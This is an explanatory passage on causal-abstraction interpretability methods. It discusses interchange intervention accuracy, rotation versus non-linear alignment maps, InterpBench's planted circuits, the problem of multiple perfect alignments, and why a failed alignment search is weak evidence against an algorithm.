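The letters p, q and r each stand for whether a pair of items matches. One network was trained to hold the values of "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer, and another to hold "q" and "p or r". Both formulas were then tested on both networks. With rotations, the formula each network was trained to use scored almost perfectly, while the other formula reached about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored close to 100% in both networks.

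So rotations can pick out the right algorithm from two candidates, at least in this easy case, where training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons. But an algorithm that the network wasn't trained to follow can still reach an IIA of 75%, as the rival did.

InterpBench (2024) extends the idea to a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Its stricter training also discourages parts outside the planted circuit from affecting the output. Without that requirement, a network can pass every swap test on the planted circuit while also computing the answer another way. A method that works on these networks may still fail on one that wasn't trained to keep its variables separate.

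### Several algorithms, one network

Controls can eliminate a false match, but more than one match may pass them. Even in very small networks, Méloux and colleagues rarely found just one perfect alignment. When several algorithms fit perfectly, we can't determine from the swaps which one the network follows, however many pairs we test.

*Parasite Features* treats this as separate from the problem it studies. Even if a network has only one alignment with a given algorithm, that alignment could be parasitic. Parasite features probably also increase the number of algorithms that fit, since they can connect any suitable pair of directions. Excluding them should shorten the list of candidates, but more than one may remain.

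### What a failed test shows

A low score means the search didn't find the variable in the places and forms it covered. The network might store the variable in another layer, spread it over several positions or encode it in a way the map can't express.

The search for an alignment can also miss one that exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on the smallest untrained Pythia model, it made no progress between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then suddenly improved. If they had stopped at 5,000 steps, they would have reported a failure. In one of five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no good alignment although the model had learned the task, and they suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough. On the same-or-different puzzle, even non-linear maps stayed near 50% when the researchers used them to look for the identity of the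 first item. Further tests suggested that the network's state contains it, so the researchers attribute the result to the limited capacity of their maps.

If the maps are unrestricted, a failed test can't count against an algorithm, because a perfect alignment exists for any network that meets the five assumptions. A failure is informative only if the hypothesis restricts where the variable is and how the network encodes it. The rotation results for the carry in Llama are evidence against a linear carry variable at the two token positions that Mueller and colleagues searched. They would be stronger evidence if the same search had first found a carry in a network trained to contain one.
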